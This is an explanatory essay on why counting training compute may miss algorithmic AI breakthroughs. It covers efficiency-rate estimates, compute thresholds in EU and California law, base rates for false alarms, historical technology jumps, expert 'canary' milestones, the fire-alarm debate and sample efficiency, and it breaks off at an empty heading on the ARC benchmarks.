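# Signposts of algorithmic breakthroughs in AI that compute tracking would miss

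## What compute tracking measures and what it leaves out

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Governments and forecasters follow AI progress largely by training compute, or by proxies such as AI chip sales and data centre construction. This practice, called compute tracking, works well as long as better models come from bigger training runs.

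Some AI progress comes from better ideas rather than more compute. An algorithmic breakthrough is a new method whose gain is well above the usual yearly improvement, or one that makes possible what no practical amount of compute did before. Such a method needs no new data centre, so an observer who only counts chips may learn of it late, perhaps when the finished model goes on sale. This possible delay is why there is interest in signposts, which are observations chosen in advance that should change one's estimate of the probability that a breakthrough has happened or is near.

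### Estimating the number from outside

Developers mostly keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and outsiders reconstruct it in one of two ways.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the operations each chip can perform per second, the length of the run in seconds, and the utilisation, which is the share of their theoretical speed that the chips reach. For example, 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, perform about 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

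The other method estimates training compute from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. Each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) requires about six operations per token, or word fragment, of training text, two when the model makes its prediction and four when the training procedure corrects it. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. According to Meta, its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

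Most developers publish neither figure, which makes estimates of their training compute much less certain. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. That fits a run of about 10^25 FLOP, if it cost $40 million at $4 per chip-hour, with 30% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic. It also fits a run of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, if it cost $80 million at $2 per chip-hour, with 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed.

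Industry totals are easier to get. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running page from a research group that follows AI trends, used chip sales to estimate that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, as of November 2026. Such a total sets an upper bound on the size of any single run, but it doesn't show how a company divides its chips between training, experiments and serving customers.

### Why compute became the yardstick

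The basic reason to track compute is that capability has risen with it. More compute lets developers train larger models on more data, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) links to better performance across many kinds of task. The report estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models is growing about fivefold a year. At that pace, training runs would be about 3,000 times larger by 2030.

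Compute is also a practical basis for enforcing rules, because chips are physical objects from a narrow supply chain and inspectors can count them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how a data centre could register what its chips have been used for and then show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. But they write that the size of a run is only "sometimes a proxy for risk", and they list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification.

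Legislators also adopted training compute as a measure. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for the most capable general-purpose models at 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at 10^26. The definition published by the California Department of Technology counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good outputs) as well as the original run. The department must review that definition every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it.

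Compute gives good advance notice because a developer knows its compute budget before a training run starts but learns the model's abilities only afterwards. It is less suited to outside verification if an honest statement about cost still leaves a tenfold range of uncertainty.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a training method yields per unit of compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines it equivalently as the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, so a method that needs half the compute for the same result is twice as efficient. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, with the efficiency of a base year's methods set to 1.

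Suppose efficiency triples every year. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start takes a third of that after one year and a twenty-seventh, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, after three. A model with that capability, which would once have crossed California's threshold, now falls below the EU's as well. A developer that still uses 10^26 FLOP has 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP of effective compute by the standards of three years before, but tracking raw compute would show no change.

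The assumed rate matters a great deal:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After three years | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

*From AGI to ASI* multiplies a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency by a 1.5-fold yearly improvement in compute per dollar and a 2.5-fold yearly rise in spending. The product is 11.25, which it rounds down to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. On those numbers, physical compute grows 3.75-fold a year, and a little under half of the growth in effective compute (on a logarithmic scale) comes from efficiency, which a count of chips doesn't measure.

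### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the range of published estimates at 3 to 60 times a year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times. Some of this spread is measurement noise, but most of it comes from researchers using one name for different quantities.

The low figures come from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ho and colleagues, in the 2024 estimate that most later work starts from, found that efficiency doubled every eight months, which is a 2.83-fold increase each year. The analysis behind Barnett's upper figure measures how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier benchmark score fell among finished models from 2023 to 2025. It rightly includes improvements made after pretraining, but it also includes gains from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on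 the outputs of another that took much more compute. The compute used to train the original model isn't counted in the new model's total.

The high figure is also fragile. It averages slopes fitted separately at each level of capability, which ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. Their weighted average is roughly 60-fold, while their median is 16-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) had a similar problem when it tried to estimate efficiency gains directly from pairs of models. If a model uses a fifth of the compute to match one released a month earlier, naively annualizing that gain gives 5^12, or about 244 million times a year.

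Efficiency may not improve at a single yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that measured gains depend strongly on the scale of training and on which older method is used for comparison. Some improvements are scale-dependent. In a hypothetical example from Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), a design saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP but is four times as efficient at 10^25. The compute budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year over the period these studies cover. Some of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may therefore be a few old ideas producing larger gains as training runs grew.

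Which figure to use depends on the question. For estimating how soon smaller developers could reach a dangerous capability, the right quantity is how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls, and 3 is probably too low because it omits improvements made after pretraining. But extrapolating 60 gives a strange result, because after three years developers could match a 10^26 FLOP model with less than a five-hundredth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Catch-up rates are only indirect evidence of whether the best models are improving faster than their compute explains.

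### Three kinds of progress that a compute count can miss

Steady efficiency gains are large but fairly regular, so a regulator who knew the rate could allow for them by lowering a compute threshold on a schedule. If nobody lowers it, these gains weaken oversight even without a breakthrough. Barnett describes how, as the compute needed for a dangerous model shrinks, training moves from large monitored clusters to small unmonitored ones, until compute-based rules stop being workable. In the limiting case, a single consumer graphics chip could train such a model.

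Gains made after pretraining are harder to account for. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text), but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. California's legal definition counts the compute used in reinforcement learning, but an outside estimate based on parameters and pretraining tokens misses it. Neither counts the compute a model uses to answer questions, although letting a model work longer on each answer is another way to make it more capable. Barnett thinks this could force governments to monitor the use of models as well as their training, but adds that dangerous amounts of this compute may need large clusters that are monitored anyway.

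A new, dramatically more compute-efficient method could make training thresholds obsolete. Barnett treats its arrival as speculative, at the opposite end of a spectrum from business-as-usual progress, and rates the change as almost impossible to reverse. Nobody can prepare for it by adjusting a threshold on a schedule, because there is no past rate to base the adjustments on.

A new method of this sort is a breakthrough by definition. Steady efficiency gains and gains after pretraining count only if they depart sharply from their own trend, though in practice this may be the more common kind of breakthrough. The reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in September 2024 are a good candidate. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the frontier has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of training. *Interpreting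 a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A break in trend like that is worth explaining, though larger training runs, as well as better methods, can lower the loss.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Until late 2026, the evidence that compute tracking was missing something important came mostly from outside estimates. On December 4, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish announced that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports McCandlish's view that compute reflects the pace of the frontier less accurately than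 outsiders expect and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up further as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

Anthropic's statement gave no totals for individual models, and "most" allows for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining, which California also counts. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26, and probably Claude Opus 5.5 as well. Nesov also suspects that Opus 4.8, one of the smaller models, benefited from distillation from a Mythos model. If so, its own total understates the compute that went into producing it.

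Nesov's reply also gives some idea of how well outside estimation works. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, corresponding to about 650 billion active parameters (those the model uses on any one token) and 120 tokens of text per parameter. After the disclosure, Nesov revised this to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter. By the six-operations rule, that is 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the earlier guess and below California's threshold instead of above it.

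backslashN thought the news was very bad for proposed international agreements that depend on verifying compute, because developers outside the monitored clusters may be closer to dangerous capabilities than the proposals assume. Nesov was less sure, because the effect depends on where those capabilities appear. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods that arrived in 2026 are about three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. Both inputs are guesses, which shows why compute totals for each model would be more useful than a statement about most of them.

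McCandlish did not conclude that governments should stop counting compute. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so it expects the lower threshold to newly cover more of its own models than theirs. McCandlish also wants regulators to look at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

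Cutting California's current compute threshold tenfold would cover most of the models it misses today. The lower threshold would keep doing so for about two years if efficiency triples annually, or about seven months at the top of the disputed range of rates. It would also cover Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that is no longer near the frontier.

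## What makes a signpost useful

Lowering a compute threshold keeps a rule useful for longer, but it doesn't help anyone notice a new method. Noticing one requires other indicators, most of which are noisier than a count of chips. Five properties determine how useful each indicator is.

People who have to act on a signpost will first ask about its lead time, which is the time left after someone has noticed the signal, checked it and agreed on a response. For outsiders, lead time can be negative. McCandlish's statement about training compute, for example, came after Anthropic had released the models concerned. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that warning would be very short, whatever the indicator.

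Sensitivity is the share of real breakthroughs that a signpost catches. Pretraining loss, for example, would have missed most of o3's improvement over GPT-4o.

A signpost's false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary developments that trigger it. People easily confuse this with the share of its alarms that are false, which also depends on how rare breakthroughs are and can be far higher.

A signpost's usefulness also depends on who can observe it. A company's researchers may see an internal test result months before release, while a regulator sees only what the company is legally required to report. A signpost that gives the company a long warning can therefore give the government none.

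Finally, developers can game an indicator to make their progress look faster or slower than it is. A company looking for investors can train on benchmark questions, or distil a small model from a large one and report only the small model's compute. A company that wants to avoid a regulator can hold back a paper or release a weaker model than its best. Indicators are harder to game when faking the signal is expensive, or when the people who keep the records have no stake in the result.

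Improving one property of a signpost often makes another worse. An observer who waits for stronger evidence gets fewer false alarms, but detects fewer breakthroughs and detects them later.

### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the event of interest, and a lagging indicator changes after it. The same indicator can be leading for one event and lagging for another. For example, a benchmark score changes after the invention of the method behind it, but it may change years before that method affects employment.

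Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Takeoff Tracker* deliberately uses lagging indicators. The lab watches 12 economic series for signs of explosive growth driven by AI, including output growth, productivity, electricity generation and capital's share of income. It chose direct measures of economic impact over what it calls "more leading, speculative indicators". A better training method would affect most of these series only after it had produced a model, the model had become a product, and the product had changed the way many firms work.

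For each series, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019 and simulates where the series would plausibly be now if that trend had gone flat after 2010. A recent value at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations counts as mild evidence of takeoff, and one at or above the 95th as strong evidence. In June 2026, two series showed strong evidence, three showed mild evidence and seven were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff".

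Each series has about a 20% chance of reaching the 80th percentile if nothing has changed, so two or three of the 12 would get there by luck, and five is less notable than it may sound. The two strong readings are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both continue long upward trends, and the method is designed to count a trend's persistence as evidence, so a trend that began before modern AI can produce a strong reading.

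The tracker's indicators are easy to observe, and they are hard for an AI company to game because much of the data comes from public statistics. They change only after an algorithmic breakthrough, with one possible exception. Real interest rates could rise beforehand if people expect to be much richer soon and so see less reason to save.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose developers and journalists make 200 striking claims about AI advances in a year, and one of them is a real breakthrough. A test that flags 90% of real breakthroughs and 5% of other claims would give an average of 0.9 true alarms and 199 × 0.05 = 9.95 false ones a year. About 8% of its alarms (0.9 / 10.85) would be true.

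This is a good test, because an alarm multiplies the odds of a breakthrough by 18 (90% divided by 5%). But the odds started at 1 to 199, so an alarm raises them only to about 1 to 11.

Whether an alarm that is right 8% of the time is worth having depends on how people respond to it, since they would investigate about 12 alarms for each real breakthrough they found. The alarm is well worth having if investigating means asking the developer for data and spending a week on independent tests, but far too disruptive if every alarm stops training runs across the industry.

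Adding a second, equally accurate test greatly reduces false alarms if it is independent of the first. If both must fire, the pair catches 81% of real breakthroughs and fires on only 0.25% of non-breakthroughs, which is about half a false alarm a year. About 62% of its alarms are then correct. However, the pair misses 19% of breakthroughs instead of 10%, and it gives no warning until the slower test fires.

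Independence here means that when one test misfires, the other is no more likely to misfire than usual. Real AI indicators aren't independent, because they share inputs and causes. If a developer trains on leaked benchmark questions, its model's capability score and capability per unit of compute both rise. A larger training run can lower pretraining loss and raise benchmark scores without any new idea. Indicators can also miss the same efficiency gain if they use the same compute estimate and it is as far off as Vladimir Nesov's first guess about the Opus 4 models.

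The table shows how quickly shared causes reduce the benefit of a second test. The share of real breakthroughs caught by the pair is fixed at 81%.

| Chance that the second test misfires when the first has | False alarms a year from the pair | How often the pair is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.5 | 62% |
| 20% | 2 | 29% |
| 50% | 5 | 14% |
| 100% | 10 | 8% |

A second benchmark result usually adds little to the evidence of a breakthrough from the first. A benchmark result combined with a sudden change in what a research team publishes is probably better evidence, since fewer ordinary events would produce both.

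One in 200 is only an illustrative figure, and the results depend heavily on it. If one claim in 20 were real, a positive result on the single test would be right 49% of the time, compared with 2% if one in 1,000 were real.

### How often technologies jump

Past technological trends provide some evidence of how rare breakthroughs are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 of them. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a trend had been rising by two units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

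Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Many of these jumps came from patchy data, so the researchers also judged which ones clearly departed from a well-established trend. Ten events met that standard and were each equal to more than a century of earlier progress. They include nuclear weapons, which put explosive energy per unit of weight about 7,000 years ahead of trend, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable.

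*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) puts the rate of these large, clear jumps at about 0.1% per trend per year. About 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. If the same share of claims about AI were real breakthroughs, the single test above would be right about 20% of the time.

That is probably too generous, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped (AI Impacts, 2019). They found a large, clear jump in 32% of their trends, and they call their results a loose upper bound. Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimates that about 4 in 50 technologies, or 8%, had big jumps, assuming that a third of the 12 apparent ones would survive closer study.

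A bigger problem with applying these numbers to AI is that AI Impacts measured jumps in years of progress. That makes sense for ships and bridges, which improved slowly, but algorithmic efficiency may triple every year. Ten years of progress at that rate is a gain of 3^10, or about 59,000 times. A method that made training ten times as efficient overnight would be a jump of only about two years, too small for AI Impacts to have counted. The study is good evidence that century-sized jumps are rare, but much weaker evidence about the smaller jumps that would matter for AI policy.

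AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, persuaded much of the field to adopt deep learning, and most histories of AI treat it as a breakthrough. AI Impacts found that its error rate was less than ten years ahead of the trend, though that trend rested on only two years of competition data. An observer waiting for a huge jump on the benchmark would have missed AlexNet's importance. Chess programs also never jumped more than ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018.

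Some jumps had visible precursors. Physicists thought the leading theory of superconductivity ruled it out above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted near that limit. The temperature was close to the existing trend, but superconductivity in a ceramic was a theoretical surprise. A year later a related ceramic worked above 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the previous rate. Anyone who had treated the first discovery as a signpost would have had about a year's warning.

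Intercontinental missiles are an even clearer case. They abruptly raised the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic, but rockets had been improving for years before they had the range to make the trip. Grace thinks someone watching rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted the jump. The AI equivalent might be a method that improves steadily in small experiments while still worse than the standard method, and then overtakes it.

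Grace also noticed that the speed of progress tends to change after a jump. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had at least one such change that coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, even a late signpost could be useful, because it would warn of faster progress to come. The statistical framework in *Jolting Technologies* (2025) targets that kind of acceleration.

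The International AI Safety Report 2026 concludes that AI progress up to 2030 could slow, plateau or accelerate, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. It also finds that improvements increasingly come from work done after pretraining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Nobody has a reliable base rate for sudden advances at that stage.

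### Choosing milestones in advance

One response to a poor base rate is to work out beforehand which advances would matter most, instead of treating all claims alike. Cremer and Whittlestone (2020) proposed a method for this in *Canaries in Technology Mines* and called the resulting milestones canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air.

The method starts with an event to anticipate and a varied group of experts. Interviewers ask these experts about things they know first-hand, such as the limits of the techniques they use every day, because few people can list the steps towards human-level AI well. Each limitation then becomes a milestone. Next, the experts draw a causal map, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes progress on B more likely. The canaries are the milestones with the most outgoing arrows. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone,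 2021) presents a later version of the method that adds bottlenecks, which are milestones that block the only route to something important.

A trial run focused on "high-level machine intelligence", an AI that matches an average adult on the key cognitive measures needed for economically relevant tasks. Interviews with 25 experts produced 34 milestones, from grammar and common sense to conscious perception. Fourteen of the experts were in machine learning or computer science, and the rest were in fields such as psychology, philosophy and neuroscience.

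The 2020 map gave two canaries. One was symbol-like representation, the ability to break observations into abstract parts and recombine them, which was expected to support grammar, mathematical reasoning and other abilities. The other was flexible memory, the ability to store, retrieve and revise knowledge. On the map, it leads to five further milestones, including continual learning and acting in environments where rewards arrive late. The 2021 version added a third canary, the ability to use concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

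These results are weaker than the method. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that they drew the map themselves, without the experts. The list of canaries also changed between versions, even though both were based on the same interviews.

Six years on, several of the milestones that were supposed to come later have arrived. Language models routinely handle grammar and reading comprehension, and the 2026 safety report found some of the most progress in mathematics. It is much harder to tell whether the canaries came first, because an observer following the map would have had trouble saying when any of the three occurred. Nobody agreed on a test for symbol-like representation, and researchers still argue about what kind of representations these models have. Flexible memory is a partial success at best. Current systems can write, search and correct notes, but lasting changes to the model itself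 usually require more training. For the third canary, heise online lists counting objects among the simple tasks that models still failed in early 2026, when they could already solve hard mathematical problems.

A useful canary, or early warning sign, needs a measurement chosen before monitoring begins and an estimate of how much warning it would give. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that reaching a canary could lead to very rapid progress on later milestones, leaving little time to prepare. They also warn that a good map of the capabilities AI lacks could serve as a research plan for building them.

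They prefer false alarms to misses and suggest a low bar for calling something a canary. In the base-rate calculation, a looser test that caught 98% of real breakthroughs but fired on 20% of other claims would give about 40 false alarms a year, and about 2% of its alarms would be correct. That could be good enough for deciding which papers an analyst reads, but not for deciding to restrict a company.

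### The fire-alarm argument

Even an accurate signpost is useless if nobody acts on it. Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* that no sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities) will ever produce agreement that it is time to act.

The title of Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" refers to a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, in which smoke began to fill a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back mainly for fear of looking foolish. On this view, a fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving the building is no longer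 embarrassing.

Yudkowsky's essay gives five reasons not to wait for a clear sign before starting work on AI safety. One is that a distant event can still require action now. If astronomers saw aliens due to land in 30 years, people would start preparing immediately. This is a strong argument for preparing early, but not against signposts, which can still help people decide when to move from research to emergency measures.

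Big developments often look distant until they are very close, even to the people responsible. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and helped to achieve it two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before overseeing one. Yudkowsky picked these cases with hindsight, though, and Grace's missile example suggests the opposite. A reader's comment under his essay explains why surprise needn't mean bad forecasting. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. If breakthroughs arrive like that, a forecaster can have the rate exactly right and still give no warning.

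Yudkowsky also argues that progress depends on what the best-informed people know, so what an average researcher knows is poor evidence about timing. Of his points, this one applies most directly to algorithmic breakthroughs, because a company can keep a new method secret. Another reader replied that the absence of public evidence is still weak evidence against a hidden breakthrough, which seems right. If half of all breakthroughs leaked before release and there were never any false leaks, hearing nothing would halve the odds of a hidden one.

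Fourth, researchers judge future difficulty by today's tools. Yudkowsky estimated in 2017 that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier. An expert's sense that a problem is hard may therefore be accurate today but a poor guide to how hard the problem will be in a few years.

Yudkowsky's essay argues that most confident predictions about AI don't come from any model of progress. He once asked a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. The essay also cites a survey in which the median forecast for full automation was 121 years away under one wording of the question and 44 under another. Readers pointed out that the group with the longer forecast had already answered questions about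 particular occupations, and may have pushed the final date back to stay consistent. Forecasters now have quantitative models, but estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from 3 to 60, which suggests that the criticism still partly applies.

Yudkowsky accepts that there may be early signs of AGI, or "smoke under the door", but expects people to argue about them until AGI exists. One reason is that people also learn about the task from each success. When Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, they learned largely that chess needed less general intelligence than they had assumed. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as milestones that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI reached all of these milestones without any consensus that AGI was imminent.

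In the main reply, Grace (2021) agrees that people tend to be less cautious when others are watching, but doubts that fear of embarrassment fully explains this. She also questions the analogy, because people often ignore real fire alarms. She thinks groups more often act as evidence builds up, discussion spreads and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. If so, the lack of a single decisive alarm matters less than Yudkowsky thinks.

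Events in late 2026 give Grace's view some support. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next frontier model by six weeks. The company also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve their successors. OpenAI and Britain's prime minister then joined the calls to pace AI, even though there was no general agreement that AGI was imminent. But the six-week delay was modest and came when AI was already advancing very quickly, so it doesn't show that people would respond in time to an early and ambiguous sign.

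Another of the essay's readers noted that people leave when a fire alarm rings partly because they have practised it since childhood, and suggested that governments might train for a somewhat arbitrary AI milestone in the same way. Governments would need to decide beforehand who checks the signal and what they may do if it is confirmed. For an alarm that is right 8% of the time, the drill might be a mandatory data request and a week of testing, with stronger measures only if a second, different kind of evidence supports the signal.

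## Sample efficiency and the speed of learning new skills

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a system needs to reach a given level of performance. It is a natural place to look for a breakthrough because people are far more sample-efficient than AI. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the text used to train a language model. Developers have compensated by collecting more data, and larger training runs usually need even more. So if a model learned language equally well from only as many words as a child hears, the likely cause would be a new method rather than a larger run.

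### The human data gap

Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that frontier models train on close to a million times as many tokens as a person takes in by adulthood. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. Developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio is 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and a million for one trained on 200 trillion, so Patel's estimate is towards the top of the range. The gap in driving is smaller. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if the 16 years before that count as training, Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

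Some people explain the gap by saying that evolution gave humans billions of years of training before birth. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the result of that training. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, while a frontier model's parameters fill terabytes. Evolution more plausibly supplied a good learning procedure, which each person uses to learn within one lifetime. If so, a very sample-efficient procedure exists and its description fits in a genome, though it may still be hard to find.

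Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens when sight and the other senses are counted along with words. If the figure is 100 billion, a model trained on 100 trillion tokens has used only a thousand times as much data as a person. He doubts that the extra data from the senses explains much, because people born blind or deaf miss a lot of it and are just as intelligent.

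Perhaps bigger models will close the gap by themselves, since they learn more from each token. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study allows a rough check. It fitted a model's pretraining loss with this formula, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

When a developer divides compute optimally between model size and data, the parameter term in the loss formula is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model has no parameter term, so it can reach the same loss with a data term 1.82 times as big. It therefore needs less data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. The formula suggests that size alone will never close a gap of a factor of thousands or more, but it describes models trained with existing methods, so a better method remains possible.

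Patel also doubts that sample efficiency in training has improved much over the last few years. He credits most progress to more and better data, including data from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a single task hundreds or thousands of times. His evidence is that open models trail closed ones by only about four months, since rivals can copy data by distillation but not a secret training method. This is only suggestive, because methods also leak and researchers publish many of them. If he is right, an observer who watched only sample efficiency would have missed most of the recent progress.

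### Three kinds of efficiency

Sample efficiency, algorithmic efficiency and skill-acquisition efficiency can each improve without the others, though they are easy to confuse. Algorithmic efficiency is about compute, while skill-acquisition efficiency is how well a system uses limited experience and built-in knowledge to become skilled at tasks it was not prepared for.

The NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, has a good example of a gain in compute efficiency alone. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists a record that cut training time by 1.6%, partly with a faster routine for symmetric matrix products. Half of a symmetric matrix mirrors the other half, so the chip can skip computing it. The result is the same, so the model learns as much from each token as before.

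Making a compute-optimal model ten times larger is one way to improve sample efficiency alone. By the Chinchilla formula, the larger model reaches the same loss on about 27% of the data, but training it takes about 2.7 times as much compute. These figures give no reason to think that the larger model would learn an unfamiliar task faster.

A model can get better at learning new skills without further training. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 Sol model on unfamiliar puzzle games. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise a long history instead of losing the oldest part. Its training data and training compute were unchanged. It also produced about a sixth as much text, which made it cheaper to run.

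### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Skill-acquisition efficiency comes from Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The AI researcher François Chollet argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. Intelligence is instead the efficiency with which a system gains skill across a range of tasks. In simplified form:

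intelligence = average over tasks of (skill gained × difficulty of generalisation) / (priors + experience)

Difficulty of generalisation is how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Suppose two systems reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. If the first needs 0.2 units of experience, it scores (0.8 × 0.5)/(0.2 + 0.2) = 1. If the second needs 3.8, it scores (0.8 × 0.5)/(0.2 + 3.8) = 0.1, although an ordinary benchmark would rank them equally.

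These numbers are made up. Real ones can't be calculated, because the full definition measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, and no general procedure can find that length. A more practical difficulty is that pretraining raises a language model's priors to the extent that the model already contains part of the solution, and outsiders can't judge how much it contains without seeing the training data.

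The formula doesn't include compute, so a system that uses $1,000 of compute on a task can score as highly as one that uses one cent's worth. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning skills efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. The measure can still serve as a signpost, as long as it would change if someone found a much better way to learn.

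### Fixed budgets of words and trials

The simplest way to measure sample efficiency is to train models on the same amount of data and compare their performance. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, does this for language. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million words in one track and at most 100 million in another. The larger limit is roughly the number of words a child has heard by early adolescence. The organizers then test the models on grammar and language understanding.

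In the first round, the organisers reported, the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. This is limited evidence that the gap is closing, because the result held only on BabyLM's own tests, which suit small models and don't cover the broad knowledge or problem-solving that people want from a large one. In the 2024 round, an entry's score was strongly linked to its training compute. Entrants got some of their sample efficiency by training on the same words many times, and from 2025 the rules limited them to ten passes.

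Reinforcement learning has a similar test called Atari 100k, which gives a program 100,000 moves, or about two hours of play, to learn each of 26 old video games. In 2021 EfficientZero became the first program to beat the human testers' typical score on this test. It nearly matched the results of DeepMind's earlier DQN program with 500 times less data by learning a model of each game and planning with it, which takes more computation per move. An observer who had treated superhuman learning speed at Atari as a signpost would have reported a breakthrough in 2021, but the language models that drove the next few years of progress didn't depend on that advance.

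### The ARC benchmarks

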